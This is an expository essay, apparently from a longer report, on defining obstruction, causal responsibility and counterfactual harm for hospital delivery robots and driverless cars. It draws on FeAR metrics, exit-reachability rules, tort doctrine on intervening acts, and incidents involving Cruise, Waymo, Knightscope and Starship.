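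Regulators have acted against obstruction without proof of an injury. In July 2026, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reported a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the agency's head, who calls the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", which treats the obstruction itself as a defect. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas now requires operators to have emergency response plans.

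None of these reports gives a rate, so they do not show whether driverless cars obstruct ambulances more often than human drivers do. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) contrasts these disruptions with Waymo's own data, which show that its cars have far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. The disruptions and the lower crash rate are compatible, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will hit fewer people but block more roads.

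Fire rules for buildings already forbid obstruction itself. American federal workplace rules, for example, do not allow materials or equipment in an exit route, even temporarily. This is easy to apply to a stack of boxes but less clear for a robot that drives through a doorway twenty times a day and sometimes pauses there, and an engineer needs a rule that the robot's controller can compute.

### Counting the options a person loses

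One candidate is *feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR), a measure of how much one agent's movement shrinks another's set of feasible moves, meaning moves that do not lead to a collision. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for agents on a grid. Each agent has 17 possible moves: it can stay where it is or move one to four squares in any of four directions.

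The measure compares an agent's actual move with the move people would normally expect of it, which the paper calls the *move de rigueur*. In one example, two agents share a lane and the expected move is to stay put. If the first agent stays, the second has six feasible moves. If the first steps closer, the second has five, so the first has removed one option in six and scores 0.17. If the first steps away, the second has seven options and the first scores −0.17. George and colleagues call an agent with a positive score *assertive* and one with a negative score *courteous*.

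Real robots do not move in squares. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, therefore define an action as an acceleration, with a strength and a direction, that stays constant over a short time window. They divide all possible accelerations into small cells. A cell counts as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision throughout the window. The *feasible action space* is the total size V of the feasible cells, and the score is

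FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V_expected is what the other person would have if the robot made its expected move and everybody else's moves stayed the same. V_actual is what they actually have. The paper adds a tiny number to the denominator so the formula still works if V_expected is zero, and limits the score to between −1 and 1.

Suppose the porter is standing just inside the storeroom while the robot waits in the corridor, where the staff expect it to stay. If it stays, he has 40 units of feasible action space. It drives into the doorway instead and leaves him 10. The score is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. The score does not depend on whether a fire starts or whether he wants to leave.

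Walls and other obstacles raise the score because they reduce the options the person starts with. If the robot took the same 30 units from somebody in an open ward who had 100, it would score only 0.3. This is sensible, since room to move matters more to somebody who has little of it.

### What the case studies show

In the 2025 paper, George and colleagues calculated scores for twelve simulated scenes. The expected move in these scenes is to keep going at the same speed and in the same direction. Some of the scores are listed below.

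| Scene | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent speeds up behind another, which can then no longer slow down | 0.5 |
| The same scene in a corridor | higher than 0.5 |
| An agent slows down where its path crosses another's | 0.1 |
| An agent speeds up where its path crosses another's | −0.2 |
| Two agents speed past each other on paths that do not meet | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Two agents close in on a third that is standing between them | 0 each |

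When two agents' paths cross, the one that slows down stays in the other's way longer than one that speeds up. A shield that makes the robot brake whenever there is doubt can therefore take options away from people.

In another scene, one agent approaches the middle agent from behind while another cuts across in front. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, whether the middle agent hits either of them or gets away. FeAR therefore counts the options an agent loses through obstruction, whether or not a collision follows, so it also registers near misses like Ackerman's.

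There is still little evidence for the measure. The scores mostly agree with the researchers' intuitions about scenes they designed, but neither paper compares the scores with the judgements of bystanders or courts.

A robot could also use FeAR to choose its next move. The 2025 paper tries this in a crowd of eight agents and finds that the best move depends on how the robot combines its scores for the different people, for example by minimising the average or the worst score. Minimising the average would be dangerous in a hospital. If a robot takes away all of one porter's options, for a score of 1, but gives nine people in the corridor slightly more room, for −0.12 each, its average is −0.008, which counts as giving people slightly more room overall.

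### Two robots in one doorway

In the last scene of the table, both outer agents score zero, although the third agent, between them, has no feasible action left. The reason is the same as when two robots push one cart. If either outer agent had made its expected move, the other would still have hit the third agent.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by replacing the moves of a whole group at once. Suppose two robots drive into the storeroom doorway, one behind the other. The porter has 10 units of feasible action space with one or both robots there, and 40 with neither. Each robot scores zero by itself because replacing only its move frees no space, but the two score 0.75 as a group.

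Scoring every possible group takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. The paper's method starts with single agents and moves to larger groups only among those it has not yet classified. It also identifies agents that matter only because of what others are doing, and ranks them lower. In a simulated scene where a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians, the individual scores show the robot restricting three of them, while the group scores show it restricting all seven.

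The researchers also ran 250 random cases in each of three scenarios, with eight agents in each case. Group effects were strongest when all the agents pushed aggressively across a junction, and weakened as the other agents got further away. Individual scores would therefore be misleading in a place like a busy doorway at the end of a shift.

### Why a parked robot scores zero

The most serious problem with FeAR is that an agent scores zero by definition when it makes its expected move, because V_expected and V_actual are then the same. In most of the case studies, the expected move is either to stay put or to keep the present speed and direction. For a robot already standing in a fire exit, both mean staying there, so it scores zero however many people are trapped behind it. The group version does not help, because replacing a move with an identical one changes nothing in any group.

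An engineer can choose a better expected move. George and colleagues point out that people may stop to look at the shelves in a supermarket aisle but not in the fast lane of a road. A hospital could likewise specify that a robot must leave a doorway as soon as an alarm sounds. That would work, but the robot's duty to move would then come mostly from the hospital's rule, and FeAR would only measure how badly the robot broke it.

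Even with the right expected move, a time window that is too short can make the score too low. A robot that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² covers half a metre in one second. If it needs to move 0.9 m to clear the doorway, the exit is still blocked at the end of a one-second window whether or not the robot sets off, so its failure to leave scores close to zero.

The window also leaves out people who are further away. Suppose the porter is standing 5 m from the door and can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². He can cover at most 4 m in two seconds, so none of his options leads to a collision with the robot in the doorway. The robot therefore scores zero even though it has shut him in.

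A longer window does not solve this, because each action is a single constant acceleration. Over ten seconds, any acceleration above 0.1 m/s² from a standing start would carry him more than 5 m, so in a small storeroom nearly all his options would run him into a wall, whatever the robot did. George and colleagues leave sequences of actions to future work. They also acknowledge that the score ignores how the current situation arose. A robot that parks in the doorway while the storeroom is empty removes nobody's options, and after the porter slips in past it, the robot is only staying where it is.

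Finally, all lost options count equally. If the robot crosses the middle of the storeroom and takes 30 of the porter's 40 units, it scores 0.75 even though the door stays open. If it takes only 3 units, but those were the only ones that led through the door, it scores 0.075, although losing them could kill him.

### Requiring a reachable exit

The obvious alternative is to protect the exit directly. Let e be the time a person needs to reach the nearest exit by a route that is wide enough for them, with every robot treated as an obstacle at its present position. If there is no such route, e is infinite. The rule is:

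G (e ≤ 60)

It requires that everyone be able to reach an exit within a minute at all times, not only after an alarm, because a fire may start before anyone notices it. A computer can work out e from a map and everyone's current position, so e can serve as an ordinary predicate, like the space another person needs to brake.

Suppose the porter walks at 1.2 m/s and the storeroom door is 12 m away, so he needs 10 s to reach it. If the robot blocks that door and there is a back door 45 m away, he needs 37.5 s, and the robot still satisfies the rule. Someone with a walking frame who moves at 0.5 m/s would need 90 s to reach the back door, so the robot would violate the rule.

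As written, the rule also forbids the robot to pass through the only doorway of an occupied room, even for two seconds. A more practical version tolerates short interruptions:

G F≤5 (e ≤ 55)

At every moment, an exit must come within 55 s of each person in the next 5 s.

The table compares this rule with FeAR in a storeroom that has one door. In the parked scene, the expected move is to stay put, and in the third scene, the time window is two seconds.

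| What the robot does | FeAR | Exit within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Drives into the doorway and stops, with the porter beside it | 0.75 | violated |
| Stays parked in the doorway | 0 | violated |
| Drives into the doorway and stops, with the porter 5 m away | 0 | violated |
| Crosses the room in front of the porter | 0.75 | satisfied |
| Takes 3 of 40 units, which were the only way out | 0.075 | violated |

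In each of these scenes, the exit rule is better than FeAR at showing whether the robot traps anybody. But FeAR measures how much a robot restricts the movement of people who can still leave, which the exit rule does not.

The two can also be combined, since the 2025 paper notes that FeAR works with other definitions of a feasible action. If the engineer counted only actions that keep an exit within reach, the parked robot would still score zero, but the robot in the last row would score 1 because it takes away all three actions that qualify.

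### Computation and errors

The exit rule takes little computation. A floor of 50 by 20 m, divided into 25 cm squares, has 16,000 squares. One search outward from all the exits finds the distance from every square to the nearest exit, and the result applies to everyone who moves in the same way. FeAR needs a separate calculation for each pair of agents. With eight agents, it requires 8 feasible action spaces for their actual moves and 56 more with one agent's move replaced, and each involves checking many accelerations for collisions. The 2025 paper says that the present version needs too much computation for real-time use and suggests training a faster program to imitate it.

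George and colleagues object to reachable sets in general, because such a set contains the places a person can get to but not the routes to them. The objection is fair because an exit a few metres away in a straight line may be on the far side of a wall, so the program has to search for an actual route.

As with braking room, the engineer needs a lower limit on what people can do. Assuming that everybody can walk at 1.6 m/s is cautious in a shield, but it is reckless here because slower people may not get out in time.

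Whether a robot blocks a person's way out can depend on who that person is. With the robot on the kerb ramp, people on foot could still get off the road anywhere else along the kerb, but Ackerman had no other safe way off. A robot that cannot tell who is using a wheelchair should assume that somebody is. FeAR also fails to distinguish between people, since in the 2025 paper every agent has the same range of accelerations.

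Other errors come from the map. If a door is locked or the back route is full of smoke, the computer may count an exit that nobody can use. The rule also misses crowding. Suppose 60 people have to leave through a door 1.2 m wide, and one person per second gets through for each metre of width. They need 50 s. A robot that takes up half a metre leaves a gap of 0.7 m, so they need 86 s, even though each person alone could still reach the exit. These numbers are rough, and a hospital could replace them by timing an evacuation drill with a robot parked beside the door.

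Like other conditions on motion, the rule does not identify who blocked the exit. To find out, the computer can recalculate e with the robot removed from the map. If the porter could then get out in time, the robot is helping to block the exit. If two robots are in one doorway, the computer would have to remove both at once, for the same reason that FeAR needed groups.

### Stopping in the doorway

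A robot's other safety rules may forbid it to move away from an exit it is blocking. Under passive friendly safety, the example robot could not set off from rest while anybody was within 1.55 m. If the porter walks up to the blocked door and stands a metre away, the robot has to stay where it is, because the distance formula does not account for whether it would drive towards him or away. An engineer could exempt movement away from people, provided that nobody is standing on the other side.

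A porter in a smoke-filled room cannot wait for a remote operator. A week before the disputed ambulance case, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) concluded that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot are much faster than the substitutes available for driverless cars.

It is safer for the robot to enter the doorway only if it can get through without stopping. A robot 0.8 m long needs 1.8 s to clear a 1 m stretch at 1 m/s. In that time it covers 1.8 m, and somebody ahead could walk 2.7 m towards it. Passive safety requires another 1.38 m at that speed, so the robot should enter only if nobody ahead is closer than about 5.9 m. That keeps people from forcing it to brake halfway, but a flat battery could still stop it in the doorway, so staff also need a way to push it out by hand.

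## When a person's own act comes between the robot and the injury

The nurse walks into the parked robot and the startled driver jumps into the path of the forklift truck, whereas the porter in the storeroom does nothing to bring about his own injury. Both the nurse and the driver act after the robot does, and neither would have been injured without doing so. Lawyers call such an act an *intervening act*, and they disagree about when it ends the responsibility of whoever acted earlier.

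### A choice as one more variable

On the fifth view, the robot's stop remains a cause of the driver's injury even though she jumps. Let S mean that the robot stops half a metre from the driver, J that she jumps, F that a forklift is passing and I that she is injured:

J = S

I = J and F

If we set S to 0, she stays where she is and I becomes 0.

Suppose another driver deliberately steps in front of the forklift, hoping for compensation, but only because the robot's stop gives her an excuse. If G stands for her greed, the first equation becomes J = S and G. Since G is 1, setting S to 0 again prevents the injury, so the stop is again a cause. The equations treat her fraud the same way as a reflex, although most people would want a rule that distinguishes them.

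### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known attempt to draw this distinction is in *Causation in the Law*, by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, quotes their rule that "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" breaks the causal connection, if the person intends to exploit the situation that an earlier event created. In their example, somebody throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die when somebody else deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The person who poured the petrol is the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would still trace the fire to the cigarette.

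Under the rule, the fraudulent driver's act ends the robot's part in the harm, but the startled driver's act does not, because a reflex is neither free nor deliberate.

The nurse is careless, but his act does not break the causal connection either, because he does not know the robot is there and is not trying to exploit it. The robot is still not the cause under another of Hart and Honoré's principles, that people pick out as the cause whatever departs from the normal course of events. After a fire, they name the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen in the air. A robot parked by a wall is normal, like the oxygen, but it would be more like the cigarette if it were parked across the foot of a dark staircase.

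What counts as normal depends on habit. A robot by the wall is unusual on the day the hospital's first robot arrives, but ordinary a year later. The same collision could therefore have one cause on the first day and another after a year.

Many legal scholars reject this approach. Jane Stapleton calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan", and other critics point out that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk. Summers accepts the second criticism but argues that psychologists have since confirmed Hart and Honoré's main claims.

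### The risks that made the conduct careless

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts consult but need not follow, uses a different test. Its 2005 draft, quoted in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009), limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". "Tortious" means wrongful in a way that allows the injured person to sue.

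Suppose a train driver fails to sound the horn, and an inattentive motorist drives onto the crossing and dies. Under an older approach, the motorist was the "final" cause of his own death and his family received nothing. Under the draft, the train driver can also be liable, because the horn is meant partly to warn inattentive motorists. The jury then divides the fault between them by percentage.

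Whether the later act was deliberate matters only because deliberate acts may be harder to foresee. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a defective car that stalls on railroad tracks, where a train driver hits it out of malice. The manufacturer is not liable, just as it would not be if a sinkhole had swallowed the car, because neither event is among the risks that made it careless to sell a car that stalls.

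Someone else's later crime does not excuse the earlier party if it was foreseeable. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023), a passer-by went to help a taxi driver whose passenger was beating him. The passenger attacked the rescuer, then stole the taxi and ran him over. The taxi company had not installed a partition or interior cameras. The jury assigned the company 45% of the fault and the passenger 55%, and the Supreme Court reinstated that verdict after a lower court had set it aside. Under Hart and Honoré's central rule, the attack would probably have broken the causal connection between the company's failure and the injury, unless the passenger was too drunk to act freely.

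The Restatement's test gives sensible results in the hospital case. Driving fast round a blind corner is careless because the robot may hit people or make them jump, so the driver's jump is one of those risks. The court in Colorado quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the law recognizes a rescuer's reaction to danger as normal. The driver's jump away from danger is at least as natural as a rescue.

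The parked robot was not careless to stand by the wall, so there is no need to ask whether the nurse's act came between it and the injury. If it had parked at the foot of the dark staircase, the nurse's inattention would not excuse it, because the reason not to park there is that people may fail to look.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that the draft misdescribes the law, since courts often refuse to hold people liable for making another person's wrong possible. For example, the draft would allow a suit against someone who co-signed a car loan for a friend prone to road rage. This is a serious objection to a summary of existing law, but it matters less to a hospital, which can choose a stricter rule for its own robots. The hospital still can't apply the test without first judging which conduct is careless, so it needs rules of conduct like those of the third view.

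### A security robot and a toddler

Two well-known disputes arose in California. According to the case law in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a later act there relieves the earlier party of responsibility if that act's results were not foreseeable.

In July 2016, a 300-pound (136 kg) Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. According to his mother, whose account appears in CNNMoney's *300-pound mall robot runs over toddler* (2016), the robot drove straight into him, hit his head, knocked him down and continued over his right foot while she tried to push it away. X-rays showed no broken bones.

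Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, prints Knightscope's reply that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, who ran backwards into its front quarter, "at which point the machine stopped". His mother said he could not run backwards. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company described video in which the robot veers away and stops, and the boy then looks back at his parents and runs into it.

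The company's two versions differ on whether the robot stopped before contact or on contact. This decides the case under the first view, because the robot satisfied passive safety only if it had stopped moving before contact. A record of speed and distance would show which version is right, and could also be checked against the mother's account.

Knightscope also said that the robot's sensors registered no vibration. This is weak evidence, because the touch may have been light or the sensors may not detect contact with a toddler. Even if the company's account is correct, toddlers in a shopping centre can be expected to change direction suddenly, so the boy's act would not excuse the robot if it had come carelessly close.

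### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to Cruise, the taxi "unavoidably struck her", then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
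|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane against the signal while the taxi speeds up from 2.5 to 6.0 m/s |
| −2.9 s | The other car, a Nissan, hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane 6.6 m ahead, and the taxi does not brake |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The taxi sets off again to pull over |
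| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to its final stop |

The commissioned report states that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The but-for test identifies the Nissan driver as a cause but does not rule out the taxi as another.

Whether the Nissan driver's act *intervened* depends on which of the taxi's actions we consider. The driver acted after the taxi had sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, which may have broken a California traffic rule, but before the taxi failed to brake. When we consider the failure to brake, the driver's act was therefore part of the situation the taxi already faced. According to the investigation, the taxi could still have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking when she entered its lane, which contradicts Cruise's use of "unavoidably".

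The dragging is the clearest part of the case because nobody else acted between the taxi's stop and its setting off again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the taxi to a safer place to stop. The taxi's own action caused the injuries from this second movement, however much the Nissan driver contributed to the first impact.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

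On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to under 6 mph (2.7 m/s) before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

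According to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*, federal investigators are asking whether the car used appropriate caution and whether 17 mph, its speed before braking, was too fast near a school at drop-off time. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the car's initial and final speeds. By the company's own figures, if the car had been travelling at √(7.6² − 2.7²) = 7.1 m/s (about 16 mph), the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it just short of the child. On the Restatement's test, a child running into the road would not excuse excessive speed near a school, because the risk of children doing so is the reason to drive slowly there.

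A cyclist in Jersey City plans to sue the robot maker Avride over a collision with one of its delivery robots on 22 October 2025. He says the robot suddenly cut in front of him and he went over the handlebars, suffering a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the South Korean newspaper article *“배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고* (이, 2026). The robot tried to continue its delivery until bystanders blocked it with their legs. Avride declined to comment in detail because of the legal proceedings, but said it programs its vehicles to follow traffic and safety rules strictly.

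The closest real parallel to the startled driver happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the robot crossed on a red light and a bus driver braked sharply. The bus hit the robot, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. Starship, the operator, blamed the robot's error on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals.

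The driver's braking came between the robot's mistake and the passengers' injuries, but it was an obvious reaction to the robot. On either legal approach, it does not end the robot's part in the harm. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, also names the robot as the cause.

### Three models of the person

Before a robot moves, its designers have to decide what to expect of people. They can treat a person as a *disturbance* that may move in any way within a speed limit, a *predictable agent* whose next movements the robot estimates, or *someone with duties*. The table applies each model to three people who collide with a parked robot.

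| Person | Disturbance | Predictable agent | Someone with duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who runs into it | Robot complies | Robot should expect this where children play | Child is too young to have duties, so the robot needs stricter ones |
| Adult reading a phone | Robot complies | Robot should warn him or move if he seems unlikely to stop | Adult failed to look |
| Person who strikes it deliberately | Robot complies | Robot complies unless there was warning | Person is at fault, except in self-defence |

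The disturbance model, which underlies passive safety, treats all three people alike. Once the robot has stopped, it has no reason under this model to do anything more for them.

A robot that makes predictions can also move out of the nurse's way. If he is 4.2 m away and walking toward it at 1.4 m/s, he will reach it in 3 s. A robot that accelerates at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s² can drive 0.8 m to the side and stop in 1.55 s, when he is still 2 m away. But he might look up and step in the same direction, and then he would walk into a robot that had just moved there.

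It is safer to warn him. Let "heading" mean that somebody who keeps their present speed and direction will reach the robot within 3 s. The rule is:

G (heading → F≤0.5 beep)

If he reacts to the beep within half a second and slows down at 2 m/s², he needs 1.2 m to stop, and he has at least 3.5 m. However, the robot would also beep at everybody who was about to walk round it, and staff would soon learn to ignore the beeps. Beeping only at people who are not looking would work better, if the robot's camera can identify them reliably.

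A robot that could predict the nurse's path but did nothing is also harder to excuse than one that could not. The Colorado court calls an act foreseeable if it is likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account. As with the degree of blame, the hospital should judge the robot by what a good system would have predicted.

The model with duties, which RSS also uses, works well for adults who know the rules, but poorly for toddlers and confused patients.

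An engineer can use more than one model. The disturbance model suits the shield, because an error there could kill somebody. The robot can use predictions to decide when to beep or move aside, since mistakes about that usually do less harm. Duties are most useful after an accident, when an investigator has time to find out who knew what.

### Hitting a robot in self-defence

Somebody who deliberately hits a robot is not always at fault. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, explain that American law generally allows force if a person reasonably believes that physical harm is imminent and responds in proportion. The belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Because a robot is property and has no right to defend itself, destroying it can be lawful even if it threatened only minor harm.

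They imagine a tired person walking home at night. A delivery robot follows quietly at a constant, safe distance, then speeds up to overtake. The robot may have obeyed every rule about distance, but the person may reasonably fear an attack and hit it. If the person breaks a hand, the injury results from a deliberate blow, but the choice to strike was hardly free or informed, so the case is closer to the driver's jump than to vandalism. Hitting a robot that has been standing by a wall for a minute is different, because normally no harm is imminent.

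Zhu and colleagues argue that courts should expect less of people who face a robot than of people who face another person, because few of us know how robots behave. In one court case, a man who had kicked somebody regained his right to self-defence by stepping back. People widely understand stepping back as withdrawing from a fight, but robots have no gesture that is as well understood.

Approaching slowly may not reassure people either. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which participants trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, possibly because they noticed it sooner. The same participants made more corrective reactions, such as stepping back, when a robot entered their personal space than when a person did. This supports counting the driver's jump as a foreseeable reaction, though stepping back in a laboratory is much milder than jumping into traffic.

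### How people assign causes and blame

Psychologists have tested Hart and Honoré's claims on people without legal training. Summers reports that McClure and colleagues used the burning bracken as one of their stories. Participants judged a person who revived the flames to be a more important cause than a wind that did the same. In several later studies, people also preferred voluntary causes to physical ones. One of these, by Lagnado and Channon in 2008, used a story about an overdose to study the effects of intention and foreseeability.

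Breaking a rule also makes somebody look more like the cause. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. Assistants and professors both usually take pens, but only assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem, and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. Judging by the test statistic, the experiment had only 18 participants, but Summers reports that many other studies have replicated the effect.

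A hospital's rules could therefore affect who seems to have caused an accident. For the same collision, people will probably blame the nurse more if the hospital forbids staff to read while walking, and the robot more if the hospital requires robots to wait in marked bays.

The evidence from experiments on robots is less complete. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) describes a study of cooperative manufacturing in which people blamed a more autonomous robot more, and themselves and their teammates less. Malle and colleagues studied a case in which an actor could divert a runaway train to save four workers at the cost of one. Participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing, but blamed a human or a humanoid robot more for diverting the train. If that carries over to hospitals, people may judge a box-shaped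 robot on wheels more harshly for staying in a doorway than they would judge a robot with a face.

Wächter and Lindner had a humanoid robot head tell four stories about other robots' decisions to 30 students, who rated the blame on an 11-point scale. The students most blamed robots that chose the greatest total benefit, especially in everyday situations such as lying to a patient for his own good. Only about 15 students heard each version of a story, so the study could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more.

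None of their four stories includes a human act between the robot's decision and the harm. A more relevant experiment would tell people about the loading bay, vary whether the driver jumps by reflex or on purpose, and ask them to divide 100 points of blame among the robot, its operator and the driver. It would need about 175 people per version to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions.

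### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some disputes about intervening acts are factual. Researchers can measure how often people jump when a robot stops half a metre away, and whether somebody reading a phone looks up at a beep. No engineer can call the jump unforeseeable if one driver in three jumps, but the robot has a good excuse if only one in a million does. Surveys can also show whether jurors regard such a jump as a free choice, which would test Hart and Honoré's account of common sense.

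These findings would not show whether a robot's rules should follow common sense. Hart and Honoré themselves conceded that we might no longer want to base legal judgements on these notions once we understood them. Suppose nine people in ten blame the nurse for his broken wrist, and a beeper would prevent most such injuries but wake patients at night. The hospital would still have to decide how much disturbed sleep to accept to protect people who do not look where they are going.

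## What the robot's action is compared with

Suppose the delivery robot shoves a visitor out of the path of a forklift truck and bruises her arm. The shove is an actual cause of the bruise, but few people would say that the robot harmed her, because the truck would otherwise have crushed her. An action harms somebody only if it causes something bad and leaves the person worse off than some *baseline*, the alternative conduct or outcome with which the action is compared.

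The most common version of this idea among philosophers is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague for a moving robot, because the robot will do something else instead. Two groups of researchers have made the account precise, one by using an action as the baseline and the other by using a level of well-being.

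### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. For a list of possible outcomes, their formula is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action the robot took, x is the circumstances it could not influence, and y is the outcome. The default action is ā, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced. The sum runs over every possible value y* of that outcome and weights each by its probability P, given what actually happened. U is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is.

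Say the visitor's utility is 1 if she is unhurt and 0.6 if she breaks her ankle, and the robot's default is to leave the cart alone. If there is a 10% chance that an orderly would have pushed the cart into her anyway, the harm of the robot's shove is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36.

Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits from cancelling harms, and a mirror-image formula counts the benefits separately. Richens and colleagues show why this matters with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but only the second treatment harms anyone. Half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

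An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two. To make it prefer the first, the designer can subtract λ·h from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. The agent then accepts harm only if the benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. In a model of doses of an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

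This comparison is difficult because nobody observes both outcomes for one patient. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a counter-argument with almost the same title, points out that a trial shows how patients do under each treatment, but not how the two outcomes go together in the same person. In the example, the two treatments would have identical trial results, and those results would be compatible with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. The paper describes an alternative, "interventionist" definition that does not need this information. An engineer with a good simulator can make the comparison more easily than a doctor, because she can replay the same scene with a different action.

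The robot can consult only its own model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm this way, using what the agent's internal model predicts for another decision in the cases where a baseline decision turned out harmless. If the robot's model wrongly includes a bolt that fixes a shelf to the wall, the robot will expect no harm from bumping into the shelf.

### A default utility

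Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an extended version of a conference paper from 2022, use a *default utility* d instead. Let x be the actual action, x′ an alternative, o the actual outcome and u(o) its utility for the person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The action harms the person if, for some alternative x′ and some outcome o′:

H1. u(o) < d

H2. x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

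"Caused" has Halpern's 2015 meaning, so the test may freeze other variables at their actual values. A further condition defines *strict* harm:

H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″)

where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have produced, with nothing frozen. H3 fails if the alternative would have been even worse for the person.

The robot's shove, which bruised the visitor but saved her from the forklift truck, shows the difference. If d is the utility of being unhurt, H1 holds because she was bruised. H2 also holds because, holding fixed that the truck did not hit her, she would have no bruise if the robot had not shoved her. But without the shove the truck would have crushed her, so H3 fails. The shove harmed her but did not strictly harm her, and Beckers and colleagues would let the robot's maker argue that it was justified.

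### Injuries that would have happened anyway

In an earlier case, a first cart broke the visitor's ankle and stopped a second cart that would have broken it a moment later. If the default action is "do not shove", the plain formula assigns zero harm to the first robot's shove, since her ankle would have broken either way.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases with *path-specific* harm. The formula stays the same, but the default action may change the outcome only along chosen causal paths, and everything off those paths keeps its actual value. If we leave out the path by which the first cart stops the second, then in the comparison without the first shove, the second cart still never reaches her and her ankle is intact. The *direct* harm is therefore 0.4, although the total harm is zero.

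Harm is *indirect* when the robot causes it through something else, such as another person's act. The robot that startles the driver injures her only by making her jump. If we hold the jump fixed, the forklift hits her whatever the robot does, so the direct harm is zero and all of the harm is indirect.

Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict on the first cart without choosing any paths, because their causal test already allows the second cart's impact to stay frozen. They object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result. The objection is fair, but their own test still has the difficulty with the cart at the fork, where cases with the same equations seem to require different verdicts. They set this problem aside as one for theories of causation in general.

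### Failing to help

Both definitions have to separate harming somebody from not doing them a favour. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin his golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simple account Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "keep the clubs" the default action. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs, so H1 fails.

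The definitions give different answers if a thief, Eve, robs Robin but would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. The default action is still for Batman to keep the clubs, so he does no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Beckers and colleagues conclude that Batman did harm Robin, who is now worse off than in their default, where he has no clubs and isn't robbed. They add that harm is morally neutral, so this does not mean that Batman is to blame.

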